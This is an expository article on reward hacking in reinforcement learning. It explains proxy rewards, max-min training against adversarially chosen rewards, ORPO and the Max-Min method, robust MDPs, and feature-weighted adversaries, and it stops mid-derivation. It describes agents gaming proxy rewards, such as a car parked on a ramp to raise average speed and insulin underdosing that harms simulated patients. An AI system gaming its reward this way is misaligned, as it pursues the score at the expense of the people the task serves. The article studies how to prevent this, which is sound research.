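# Adversarial rewards built from known features, and what happens when the features are wrong

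## What are proxy rewards, adversarial rewards and reward features?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. A formula called the reward function scores each of the agent's actions, and training adjusts the agent's behaviour to raise the scores. Designers can seldom write down exactly what they want, so they write a reward function that approximates it. An agent that becomes very good at raising the score may then do so in ways nobody wanted, which researchers call reward hacking.

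If the formula is only roughly right, the designer can consider every reward function that could plausibly be the right one, and train the agent to do as well as possible on whichever of them suits it worst. An imagined opponent, called the adversary, chooses that function. How cautious the agent becomes depends on how much freedom the adversary has. A common way to limit that freedom is to assume that the right reward is a weighted sum of a few known quantities, called features, such as speed or the number of infections. The adversary can then choose only the weights. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, trained agents with and without this assumption, and also scored them on features that the training had left out.

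### Policies and returns

The usual model of the agent's situation is a Markov decision process. It has a set of states $s$, a set of actions $a$, a probability $p(s' \mid s,a)$ for each possible next state, a distribution over starting states, a reward function $R(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, with $0 \le \gamma < 1$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on earlier ones. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking each action in each state.

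The discounted return of a policy adds up the rewards it earns, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi,R) = (1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[R(s_0,a_0) + \gamma R(s_1,a_1) + \gamma^2 R(s_2,a_2) + \cdots\big].$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away counts about 37% as much as the same reward now. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the discount weights sum to one, so $J$ is a weighted average of the reward per step rather than a total.

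The sum runs over time, but it is often handier to sort it by place. The occupancy measure of a policy,

$$\mu_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t\,\Pr(s_t=s,\ a_t=a \mid \pi),$$

is the discounted share of time that the policy spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. (The term $\Pr$ is the probability that step $t$ finds the agent in that state, taking that action.) Multiply each share by the reward for that pair, add up, and the return comes back:

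$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,R(s,a).$$

An agent that spends 70% of its discounted time cruising, at a reward of 2, and 30% braking, at a reward of −1, has a return of 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × (−1) = 1.1.

This formula is linear in both the reward and the occupancy measure. A policy's return under the sum of two rewards is therefore the sum of its returns under each. Under any single reward, a policy whose occupancy measure is halfway between those of two other policies has a return halfway between theirs.

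Return is linear in the occupancy measure $\mu_\pi$ but not in the policy $\pi$, because averaging two occupancy measures is not the same as averaging two policies' action probabilities. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) mix two policies by tossing a coin once at the start and following the chosen policy throughout. This averages the occupancy measures, while tossing the coin again at every step generally does not. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, by Skalse, Howe and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a hallway and two policies, "always go left" and "always go right". One toss at the start sends the agent in a single direction, while a toss at every step makes it wander back and forth.

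### Proxy and true reward in the traffic-merging task

The true reward expresses what the designer wants, but it is not available during training. The agent instead gets a proxy reward, which is imperfect.

A simulated highway task in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) illustrates the difference. Cars from an on-ramp must merge into traffic. Most of the cars follow the Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for human driving in which cars go as fast as possible but slow down when too close to the car ahead. The agent controls the acceleration of the few remaining cars. It observes the position and velocity of each one, and of the cars directly in front of and behind it.

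In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the two rewards differ in one term:

| | First term (weight 1) | Second term (weight 1) | Third term (weight 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | velocity | acceleration | headway |
| True reward | commute time | acceleration | headway |

Headway is the gap between vehicles. The terms are signed so that shorter commutes and gentler accelerations score higher. The experimenters can compute both rewards because this is a simulator, but they train on the proxy and use the true reward only for evaluation.

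Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) point out in *Correlated Proxies* that under ordinary human driving, people get home sooner when cars move faster. Velocity therefore looks like a sensible proxy for commute time, but the relationship can fail when training finds an unusual way to drive. Pan and colleagues found that small neural networks learned to merge onto the highway, slowing the other traffic slightly, whereas larger ones learned to stop the car on the ramp and leave it there. This raises average velocity because the cars on the highway greatly outnumber those on the ramp.

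Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 cars are on the highway and one is on the ramp, each with a kilometre to go. If the ramp car merges, all 21 travel at 20 metres per second and take 50 seconds. If it stops, the other 20 speed up to 25 metres per second and take 40 seconds. Average velocity rises from 20 to about 23.8 metres per second. But if the ramp car waits for an hour, the average commute rises from 50 to about 210 seconds, and it keeps growing the longer the car waits.

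To call this reward hacking, and not just a mediocre result, requires a threshold. Laidlaw and colleagues take it from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ (they say "base policy"), a known and acceptable way of acting. In the traffic task of Liu and colleagues, the reference policy is a network trained to imitate the Intelligent Driver Model. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy satisfies

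$$J(\pi,R_{\text{true}}) < J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R_{\text{true}}).$$

The definition also requires the proxy to be correlated with the true reward on the state-action pairs that the reference policy visits, which rules out rewards that were never sensible proxies. In the traffic experiment of Laidlaw and colleagues, the true reward fell from about −2,280 under the reference policy to about −57,380 after unrestrained training on the proxy.

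Skalse and colleagues use a much stricter test. They call a proxy hackable if it ranks some pair of policies in the opposite order from the true reward. Their example is a cleaning robot whose owner cares equally about the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen, but whose proxy rewards only cleaning the attic. The proxy ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both other rooms, while the owner would rank them the other way. When all policies are allowed, a proxy passes only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, apart from the trivial case where one of the two rewards scores all policies the same. The test is so hard to pass because return is linear. It is useful as a warning, but nearly every proxy anyone would write fails it. The comparison with a reference policy is more practical because it shows whether the designer would have done better to leave the old policy in place.

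### The worst plausible reward

Let $\mathcal{R}$ be the adversarial reward set, the set of rewards that the designer considers plausible. The max-min objective is

$$\max_\pi\,\min_{R\in\mathcal{R}} J(\pi,R).$$

Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, describe an objective of this kind as a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. The "max player" commits to a policy, and the "min player" then picks the reward on which that policy does worst. Moving second gives the min player no advantage in their setting, where the max player may mix policies at random and the min player picks non-negative weights that sum to one. Under these conditions, von Neumann's minmax theorem gives the game the same value in either order.

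Suppose that in the traffic task, $\mathcal{R}$ contains both the velocity-based and the commute-based reward. Blocking the ramp does very well on the first and terribly on the second, so the adversary picks the second. A policy that merges sensibly does tolerably on both, so its worst-case return is higher. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, a policy's true return is at least its worst-case return, even if nobody knows which reward is the true one. This guarantee no longer holds if the true reward is outside $\mathcal{R}$.

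Max-min is not the only way to choose a policy when the reward is uncertain. A designer could also maximise the average return over $\mathcal{R}$, or minimise regret, which is the gap between a policy's return and the best return that any policy could get under the same reward. The three rules can disagree completely. Here are three made-up policies and two plausible rewards:

| Policy | Return under $R_1$ | Return under $R_2$ | Worst return | Average return | Largest regret |
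|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 6 | **6** | 6 | 14 |
| C | 16 | 3 | 3 | 9.5 | **4** |

If the choice is among these three, max-min takes B, averaging takes A, and minimising the largest regret takes C.

Averaging is the least cautious of the three. A policy's return is linear in the reward, so its average return under many rewards equals its return under the average reward. The agent therefore trains on a single fixed reward, and the uncertainty around that average has no effect. If the plausible rewards are spread evenly around the proxy, their average is the proxy, so averaging is the same as training on the proxy.

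Minimising regret is a more serious alternative to max-min. Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, argue that max-min produces overly conservative policies because it optimises against the worst reward even when no policy could do well under it. A policy has regret under a reward only if another policy would have done better under that reward. In the table, choosing B to guard against $R_2$ gives up 14 points under $R_1$. Lutz, Vos and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies*, also describe regret as less conservative, though they note that robust planning methods have mostly maximised worst-case value. Switching to regret doesn't require changing the order of moves. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025), the agent still reveals its policy before an adversary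 acts to maximise expected regret.

One reason to stay with max-min is that it is easier to compute than regret. To measure regret, the adversary has to find both a reward and the best policy for it, and the exact method of Regan and Boutilier repeatedly solves an optimisation problem with a yes-or-no variable for every state-action pair. A good choice of $\mathcal{R}$ also removes part of the objection to max-min. Liu and colleagues require all rewards in the set to have the same average under the reference policy, so the adversary cannot pick a reward that is low everywhere. Maximising the worst return is then the same as maximising the worst-case gain over the reference policy. This is still more cautious than using regret, but it measures performance against a policy the designer already has.

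### Features, weights and feature expectations

A feature is a known numerical function of state and action. In Abbeel and Ng's driving examples, one feature indicates whether the car has just collided with another car, and another indicates whether it is in the middle lane. Abbeel and Ng remark that they can drive competently but could not confidently write down a reward for "driving well". They could list what matters, but not how to trade the items off against each other. They therefore assume that the features $\phi(s,a) = (\phi_1,\dots,\phi_k)$ are known, that the weights $\theta = (\theta_1,\dots,\theta_k)$ are unknown, and that the reward is the weighted sum of the features, $R(s,a) = \theta^\top\phi(s,a)$.

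Put this into the occupancy formula and the weights come out of the sum:

$$J(\pi,R) = \sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\theta^\top\phi(s,a) = \theta^\top\sum_{s,a}\mu_\pi(s,a)\,\phi(s,a) = \theta^\top\psi(\pi).$$

The vector $\psi(\pi)$ holds the policy's feature expectations, its average discounted value for each feature. (Abbeel and Ng leave out the factor $1-\gamma$, so their feature expectations are totals and not averages. Nothing else changes.)

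For the traffic proxy, $\phi$ = (velocity, acceleration, headway) and $\theta$ = (1, 1, 0.1). A policy with feature expectations of (0.5, −0.2, 1.0), for example, has a return of 0.5 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4. If the weight on velocity were only 0.2, the same policy would have a return of 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.1 = 0. We can calculate this without running the simulator again, because the three feature expectations determine the policy's return under any weighting.

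However, they determine it only for rewards built from velocity, acceleration and headway. An adversary that can only reweight those three features can test a policy against many rewards, but it cannot in general produce this task's true reward, which depends on commute time.

### Two uses of "adversarial reward"

In this setting the true reward is fixed but unknown, and the adversary exists only inside the training procedure. Regan and Boutilier use "adversarial reward function" in nearly the same sense, to mean the plausible reward that maximises a given policy's regret.

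The term "adversarial rewards" has a different meaning in online learning, where an agent keeps learning over many episodes. *Online Convex Optimization in Adversarial Markov Decision Processes* (Rosenberg and Mansour, 2019) studies a loss function, which is a reward with the sign reversed, that can change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. These changes actually happen, and the agent has to learn despite them. The two meanings are easy to confuse because work on online learning often assumes known features too, as *Online Learning in MDPs with Linear Function Approximation and Bandit Feedback* (Neu and Olkhovskaya, 2020) does.

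*Differentially Private Policy Optimization in Linear MDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (He, 2026) is a recent example. Before each episode, an adversary sets new weights on known reward features. It may react to statistics that the learner has already released, but not to what happens during the episode. The learner sees the reward function after the episode and updates its policy. "Regret" also has a different meaning in this setting. It is the total shortfall, over all episodes, against the best single policy in hindsight. With a max-min policy, by contrast, the adversary responds to the policy only during training. The policy then faces a single true reward, which may or may not have been among those the adversary could pick.

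## What does an adversary do when it may choose any reward?

The adversary needs some limit, because if it could choose any function of state and action, it could push every policy's return as low as it liked, and the max-min objective would no longer separate good policies from bad ones. The main limit Liu and colleagues impose is that the chosen reward must have a given correlation with the proxy. The reward can otherwise take any form, and it need not depend on speed, headway or any other feature a designer could name. They call training against this adversary Max-Min.

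### Rewards that correlate with the proxy

The limit comes from Laidlaw and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking already requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward. To make this precise, write $\tilde R$ for the proxy, $R$ for another reward, $\mu_{\text{ref}}$ for the reference policy's occupancy measure, and $\sigma$ for a reward's standard deviation over it. The two rewards are r-correlated if

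$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\!\left[\frac{\tilde R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},\tilde R)}{\sigma_{\tilde R}}\cdot\frac{R - J(\pi_{\text{ref}},R)}{\sigma_R}\right] = r, \qquad r>0.$$

This is the ordinary correlation coefficient, with each state-action pair weighted by the time the reference policy spends there. With $r = 0.6$, a straight-line fit on the proxy accounts for $0.6^2 = 36\%$ of the variance of $R$ and leaves 64% unexplained.

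Some earlier work on robust decision-making assumed that the proxy is never wrong by more than a fixed amount in any state. Laidlaw and colleagues object that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states, as with the car that stays parked on the ramp. Their definition allows for this, provided the reference policy rarely or never visits those states.

### ORPO

Laidlaw and colleagues used the definition to build a training method, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO). From here on, $R$ and the proxy, written $P$, are both normalised to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy, which simplifies the formulas. A policy's return under $R$ is then its improvement over the reference policy, in standard deviations.

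The method also needs a measure of how far a policy has moved. The density ratio $L(s,a) = \mu_\pi(s,a)/\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)$ is 2 where the new policy spends twice as much time as the reference policy. The chi-squared divergence is

$$\chi^2 = \sum_{s,a}\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)^2}{\mu_{\text{ref}}(s,a)} - 1 = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[L^2] - 1.$$

It is zero if the two occupancy measures are the same, and it grows quickly when the new policy spends time where the reference policy rarely went. A pair that takes up 10% of the new policy's time adds 1 to the sum if it took up 1% of the reference policy's time, and 10 if it took up 0.1%.

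The difference $P - rR$ has mean 0 and variance $1-r^2$ under the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how large its average can become under the new policy:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P - rR] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[(L-1)(P-rR)] \le \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

Rearranging gives a floor under the unknown return:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R] \ge \frac1r\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}\Big).$$

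ORPO maximises the expression in brackets, which is the proxy return minus a penalty for moving away from the reference policy. The penalty is heavier when the correlation is weaker.

The penalty applies to occupancy measures because small changes in action probabilities can add up. In a simulator of diabetes patients, the policy doses insulin and the proxy rewards lower insulin costs. Giving only slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step can still leave patients with glucose levels far outside the healthy range. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalised differences in action probabilities, as developers usually do when training language models on human feedback, the median true reward was about −74,800, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. Penalising differences in occupancy raised it to about −47,600, and training on the true reward reached −43,400. These figures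 are for the penalty strength that gave the best true reward, so a designer who cannot see the true reward should expect somewhat worse results.

### Deriving the worst reward

ORPO maximises a lower bound on a policy's performance, but the policy may do better than that bound even under the worst r-correlated reward. Liu and colleagues compute the worst case exactly.

A policy's return depends on its own occupancy measure, while the limits on the reward refer to the reference policy's. The density ratio connects the two, since $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[L R]$. For a fixed policy, the adversary therefore has to solve

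$$\min_R\ \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[LR] \quad\text{with}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[R]=0,\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[R^2]=1,\quad \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[RP]=r.$$

Fixing the mean and variance costs nothing. Other values would shift and stretch the worst-case returns of all policies alike, without changing their order.

Liu and colleagues solve this with Lagrange multipliers and then use geometry to show that the solution is the true minimum. The geometry alone is enough to get the answer. Treat each function of state and action as a vector, and let the dot product of $f$ and $g$ be $\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[fg]$. Normalised rewards have length 1, and uncorrelated rewards are at right angles. Every reward that meets the three conditions then has the form

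$$R = rP + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;U,$$

where $U$ has length 1 and is at right angles to both $P$ and the constant function. The adversary can choose only the direction of $U$.

The density ratio splits up in the same way:

$$L = 1 + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]\,P + L_\perp.$$

Here $L_\perp$ is the part of the policy's change in behaviour that the proxy does not account for. By Pythagoras, its squared length is $\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2$, which also shows that this quantity cannot be negative. The return is the dot product of $L$ and $R$:

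$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[R] = r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P] + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[L_\perp U].$$

To make this as small as possible, the adversary points $U$ directly away from $L_\perp$. The worst-case return is

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2},$$

and the reward that produces it is

$$R^* = rP - \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\frac{L - 1 - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]\,P}{\sqrt{\chi^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2}}.$$

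In the worst-case return, $r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]$ is the policy's gain on the proxy, scaled down by $r$ because the proxy only partly matches the true reward. The factor $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ is the size of the part of the reward that the proxy does not determine. The last square root is the length of $L_\perp$.

The allowed rewards have a variance of exactly 1, so they lie on the surface of a sphere. This set is not convex, because the straight line between two of its members leaves the set and passes through the inside of the sphere. Minimisation still cannot get stuck at a point that is only locally best, as it can on other non-convex sets, because the return is linear in $R$, and a linear function on a sphere has one lowest point, one highest point and no other stationary points. (If $L_\perp$ is zero, all allowed rewards give the same return.) Filling in the sphere would make the set convex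 without changing the worst case, since a linear function on a ball reaches its minimum on the surface.

If the true reward is one of the r-correlated rewards, the worst-case return is a lower bound on the policy's true improvement over the reference policy, measured in standard deviations of the true reward. If this bound is positive, the policy is not reward hacking. The guarantee applies only to policies that stay within the state-action pairs the reference policy visits.

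### A two-lane example

In an invented road example, the reference policy spends equal time in each of four situations. The proxy rewards speed. Both candidate policies drive fast 80% of the time, but one favours the left lane.

| | Fast, left lane | Fast, right lane | Slow, left lane | Slow, right lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised proxy | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reference policy's time | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
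| Even policy's time | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Left-leaning policy's time | 50% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| Worst reward for the left-leaning policy, $r=0.6$ | −0.53 | 1.73 | −0.60 | −0.60 |

Both policies have an average proxy reward of 0.6. The even policy has $\chi^2 = 0.36 = 0.6^2$, so its penalty is zero and its return is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 under every r-correlated reward. The left-leaning policy has $\chi^2 = 0.44$. Its worst-case return is $0.36 - 0.8\sqrt{0.44-0.36} \approx 0.13$, because the adversary penalizes the one thing this policy does that is not reflected in the proxy reward.

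As the policy changes during training, the worst reward $R^*$ changes too. Liu and colleagues derive a gradient that is, apart from a scale factor, the ordinary policy gradient for the current $R^*$, so each update is a normal reinforcement learning step on whichever reward is worst at that moment.

### How Max-Min differs from ORPO

Both methods subtract a penalty from the proxy return. Dividing the Max-Min objective by $r$ does not change which policy is best, and it makes the two easy to compare:

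| | Penalty weight | Weight at $r=0.3$ | Weight at $r=0.9$ | Size of the change penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO | $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ | 0.95 | 0.44 | $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |
| Max-Min | $\sqrt{1-r^2}/r$ | 3.18 | 0.48 | $\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2}$ |

ORPO penalizes every move away from the reference policy, including moves that the proxy fully accounts for. Max-Min penalizes only the part of a move that the proxy does not account for, but at a higher rate. On the two-lane road, ORPO's formula guarantees the even policy an improvement of 0.20, although its actual improvement is 0.36 whichever r-correlated reward is true. For the left-leaning policy, the figures are 0.12 and 0.13. Max-Min's guarantee is never smaller than ORPO's, because it is the exact minimum improvement and no valid lower bound can exceed that.

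However, the two methods agree on which policies are safe. A little algebra shows that both guarantees are positive under exactly the same condition:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P] > \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2}.$$

Dividing both sides by $\sqrt{\chi^2}$ turns the left side into the correlation $\rho$ between the density ratio and the proxy under the reference policy. The condition is then that $\rho$ is positive and $\rho^2 + r^2 > 1$. Max-Min therefore certifies only policies that ORPO's bound also certifies, but it changes the size of the guaranteed improvement, and so which of the safe policies ranks highest.

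The condition also depends heavily on $r$, which nobody can measure while the true reward is hidden. The policy's changes in behaviour must have a correlation of at least 0.44 with the proxy when $r=0.9$, and at least 0.95 when $r=0.3$. Underestimating $r$ is safer than overestimating it because, for any policy that does at least as well as the reference policy on the proxy, the worst-case return rises with $r$. The guarantee therefore still holds if the real correlation is higher than assumed, but no longer applies if it is lower.

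Liu and colleagues tried several values of $r$ and kept the one whose policy had the best worst-case return. This was $r = 0.3$ for traffic and $r = 0.9$ for glucose. They concede that it is unclear which worst-case reward is meaningful when the exact correlation is unknown. Worst-case returns at different values of $r$ are also hard to compare, because a higher $r$ means a weaker adversary.

### State-by-state and coupled reward sets

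Max-Min is one of many methods for robust Markov decision processes, in which the rewards or transition probabilities are known only to lie in some set. Most of these methods let the adversary choose separately in each state. Researchers call sets that allow this rectangular, because two independent intervals form a rectangle.

*Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization* (Derman, Geist and Mannor, 2021) proves that when the set of possible rewards is rectangular, planning against the worst reward is the same as planning with the original reward minus a penalty on the policy. Suppose the adversary may move the vector of action rewards in each state by a distance of up to $\alpha$. It can then lower the expected reward in that state by at most $\alpha\lVert\pi_s\rVert$, where $\pi_s$ is the vector of action probabilities. With two actions, the length of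 $\pi_s$ is 1 for a policy that always takes the same action and about 0.71 for one that chooses between them with equal probability. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to randomize its actions within each state.

Replacing the adversary with a penalty also takes much less computation. On a 5 × 5 grid with uncertain rewards and transitions, Derman and colleagues evaluated a policy in 0.02 seconds using penalties. Solving the adversary's problem at each step gave the same values but took 54.8 seconds.

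A correlation does not fit this scheme, because the rewards the adversary chooses in one state limit what it can choose in the others. On the two-lane road, if it gives driving fast in the left lane the lowest reward it can, −0.53, it must give 1.73 to driving fast in the right lane. A rectangular adversary with the same range in each situation could give −0.53 to driving fast in both lanes and −1.73 to driving slowly in both. The even policy would then score −0.77 instead of 0.36. The reference policy would score −1.13 instead of 0, so the worst-case return would no longer measure improvement over it.

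This kind of exaggeration is easy to produce by accident. Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve a decision process, computes the value of each state from the values of the states that can follow it. Its robust version picks the worst reward for each state separately. Gadot, Derman and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Non-rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization*, prove that when the reward set is coupled, this procedure instead solves the problem for the smallest rectangular set containing it. That rectangular set can be much larger than the coupled one when there are many states.

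The link between robustness and penalties can still hold when the states are coupled. Gadot and colleagues let the adversary change the whole table of rewards by a total distance of $\alpha$, and the worst-case return is then the original return minus $\alpha$ times the length of the occupancy measure. This penalty applies to the whole occupancy measure instead of the action probabilities in each state, and it pushes the agent to spread its time over many state-action pairs. Liu and colleagues later wrote that the link no longer applies once the states are coupled, which is too strong, since their own objective is a proxy return minus a penalty.

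Their approach extends to weighted distances, and this shows where ORPO and Max-Min fit. Suppose the adversary may choose any reward within a distance $\alpha$ of the normalised proxy, with each pair weighted by the reference policy's occupancy:

| What the adversary must respect | Penalty |
|---|---|
| Distance only | $\alpha\sqrt{\chi^2+1}$ |
| Distance, and the proxy's mean under the reference policy | $\alpha\sqrt{\chi^2}$ |
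| Distance, mean, and no change along the proxy itself | $\alpha\sqrt{\chi^2-\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2}$ |

With $\alpha=\sqrt{1-r^2}$, the second row is ORPO's penalty. The third row has the same form as Max-Min's penalty, but Max-Min's weight is larger because its rewards keep only a fraction $r$ of the proxy. Each extra condition on the adversary makes the agent less cautious.

Gadot and colleagues also compared coupled and rectangular sets by experiment. They trained policies on one reward table and tested them on 1,000 others with random errors that were correlated across states. In the worst 5% of cases, the policies trained against a coupled set did better, and their results depended less on the choice of $\alpha$. The test errors were coupled, so the experiment supports using coupled sets when the designer's mistakes are linked across states. A designer who overrates speed makes that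 kind of mistake, because the error appears in every state where cars move fast.

Recent work on coupled sets has mostly dealt with uncertain transitions. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes reward uncertainty as well studied and focuses on transitions, which it considers much harder. *Non-Rectangular Average-Reward Robust MDPs* (2026) also studies transitions, and notes that common statistical methods, such as joint confidence regions, naturally produce coupled sets. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) covers uncertain rewards as one of several extensions of a theory built around transitions. Rewards are easier because changing them does not change which states a policy visits, so the policy's occupancy measure stays fixed and its return is linear in the adversary's choice. Changing the transitions also changes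 the occupancy measure, and the general problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves all large cases efficiently.

### Places the reference policy never goes

All three conditions on the adversary constrain averages over the reference policy's occupancy measure. A state-action pair that the reference policy never visits has zero weight in these averages, so the adversary can give it any reward, however negative. If a policy ever visits such a pair, its worst-case return has no lower limit.

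In the traffic task, this is partly what the designer wants. Human drivers hardly ever stop permanently on a ramp, so a policy that does so receives an enormous penalty. But a clever and harmless way of merging that human drivers never use would receive just as large a penalty, because the penalty depends only on how often the reference policy was in a situation, not on what happens there. How much an agent can safely improve therefore depends on how varied the reference policy is. A reference policy that explores a little at random visits more situations, so the correlation constrains the reward in more of them.

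In practice, whether the reference policy seems never to visit a state-action pair also depends on the sample. Liu and colleagues used batches of 40,000 for traffic, and a pair that takes up a millionth of the policy's time will usually not appear in a batch of that size.

### Estimating the density ratio

The penalty depends on the density ratio, which is easy to estimate only in small problems, by counting visits. In larger ones, both ORPO and Max-Min train a second neural network, the discriminator, to tell the new policy's state-action pairs from the reference policy's. Its output $d(s,a)$ comes from minimising

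$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}\big[\log(1+e^{d})\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\log(1+e^{-d})\big].$$

The best possible $d$ is the logarithm of the density ratio, so $e^{d}$ is an estimate of $L$. The exponential magnifies errors in $d$. If $d$ is too low by 2, the estimated ratio is too low by a factor of more than 7.

Liu and colleagues found a problem of this kind in the original ORPO code. The discriminator got only a few updates for each policy update, and its loss in the traffic task stayed at about 1.4. A discriminator that always outputs 0, and so treats the two policies as identical, has a loss of $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$. The estimated penalty would then be close to zero wherever the policy went. Liu and colleagues saw ORPO's policies go to places that the reference policy rarely or never visited, so the loss was not flat because the policies were alike. When they trained the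 discriminator much longer, its loss in the traffic task fell below 0.2. This also greatly reduced the time that policies spent in places outside the reference policy's usual range, with ORPO's objective unchanged.

Longer training brought little improvement, however, in the glucose task and in a pandemic simulator where the policy sets the level of lockdown restrictions, and Liu and colleagues stopped it early. They found no unvisited state-action pairs in these tasks, but they say the discriminator may have failed to detect rare events.

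They also prove that the average error of the estimated ratio shrinks at least as fast as $n^{-1/4}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. At that rate, halving the error takes 16 times as much data. But this bound is on the average error under the reference policy, while $\chi^2$ depends on the square of the ratio, so its largest contributions can come from places that the reference policy seldom visits, where there are few samples to learn from.

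### Rewards that nobody would hold

Better estimates would not make the worst reward more believable. On the two-lane road, the adversary gives 1.73 to driving fast in the right lane and −0.53 to driving fast in the left lane. No designer holds that view, and the adversary chose it only because the policy favours the left lane. If the policy favoured the right lane, the values would swap. In general, $R^*$ is a scaled-down proxy minus a penalty on whatever the policy does more often than the proxy would explain. It has the right correlation with the proxy but need not otherwise reflect anything a person could want.

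In a large environment this makes the agent very cautious. Any real change in behaviour alters the frequency of thousands of things, such as lane positions, gaps and the exact timing of braking. Most of them have nothing to do with the proxy and do not matter to anyone. The adversary may assign a value to each of them, so they all add to $\chi^2$ and lower $\rho$. If no available policy reaches $\rho^2 + r^2 > 1$, the objective cannot rise above zero, and copying the reference policy is optimal.

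Liu and colleagues say they add structure because of this over-caution and the implausible rewards. They let the adversary choose only among weighted sums of known features. If speed were the only feature on the two-lane road, the adversary could not treat the two lanes differently, and the left-leaning policy would incur no penalty for its choice of lane.

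## What changes when the reward must be a weighted sum of known features?

An adversary restricted to known features chooses only their weights, which in the traffic task means three numbers. Its rewards must still be r-correlated with the proxy, so the unrestricted adversary could also choose any of them. The restricted adversary therefore can't push a policy's return lower than the unrestricted one can. The restriction raises the worst-case return of some policies a lot and of others not at all, so training may end with a different policy.

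### The worst weights

Liu and colleagues use unmodified features and require non-negative weights, so they have to solve the resulting equations numerically. If the features have mean zero and the weights can be positive or negative, a short derivation gives a formula for the worst case that is almost identical to Max-Min's.

To centre the features, subtract from each one its average under the reference policy, so that $\bar\phi = \phi - \psi(\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Every weighted sum of centred features then has mean 0 under the reference policy. Let $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\text{ref}}}[\bar\phi\bar\phi^\top]$ be the features' covariance matrix, and let $\Delta = \psi(\pi) - \psi(\pi_{\text{ref}})$ be the change in feature expectations from the reference policy to the new one. Suppose also that the normalised proxy is itself a weighted sum of the features, $P = w^\top\bar\phi$, as it is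 in the traffic and pandemic tasks. For a reward $R = \theta^\top\bar\phi$, the adversary has to solve

$$\min_\theta\ \theta^\top\Delta \quad\text{with}\quad \theta^\top\Sigma\,\theta = 1,\quad \theta^\top\Sigma\,w = r.$$

The objective is the policy's return. The first condition gives the reward a variance of 1, and the second gives it the right correlation with the proxy.

The geometry is the same as before, with weight vectors in place of whole reward functions. Let the dot product of two weight vectors $a$ and $b$ be $a^\top\Sigma\,b$. Every allowed weight vector then has the form

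$$\theta = r\,w + \sqrt{1-r^2}\;u,$$

where $u$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $w$. With three features, $u$ can point anywhere on a circle. With two, it has only two possible directions. With one feature, $u$ has nowhere to point, and the only normalised reward that agrees with the proxy at all is the proxy itself. The glucose task has a proxy of this kind, and Liu and colleagues leave the linear method out there because the linear formulation would be trivial.

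The adversary points $u$ directly away from whatever part of the policy's change the proxy does not account for. The worst-case return is

$$r\,\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P] - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{D^2 - \mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}[P]^2}, \qquad D^2 = \Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta,$$

and the weights that produce it are

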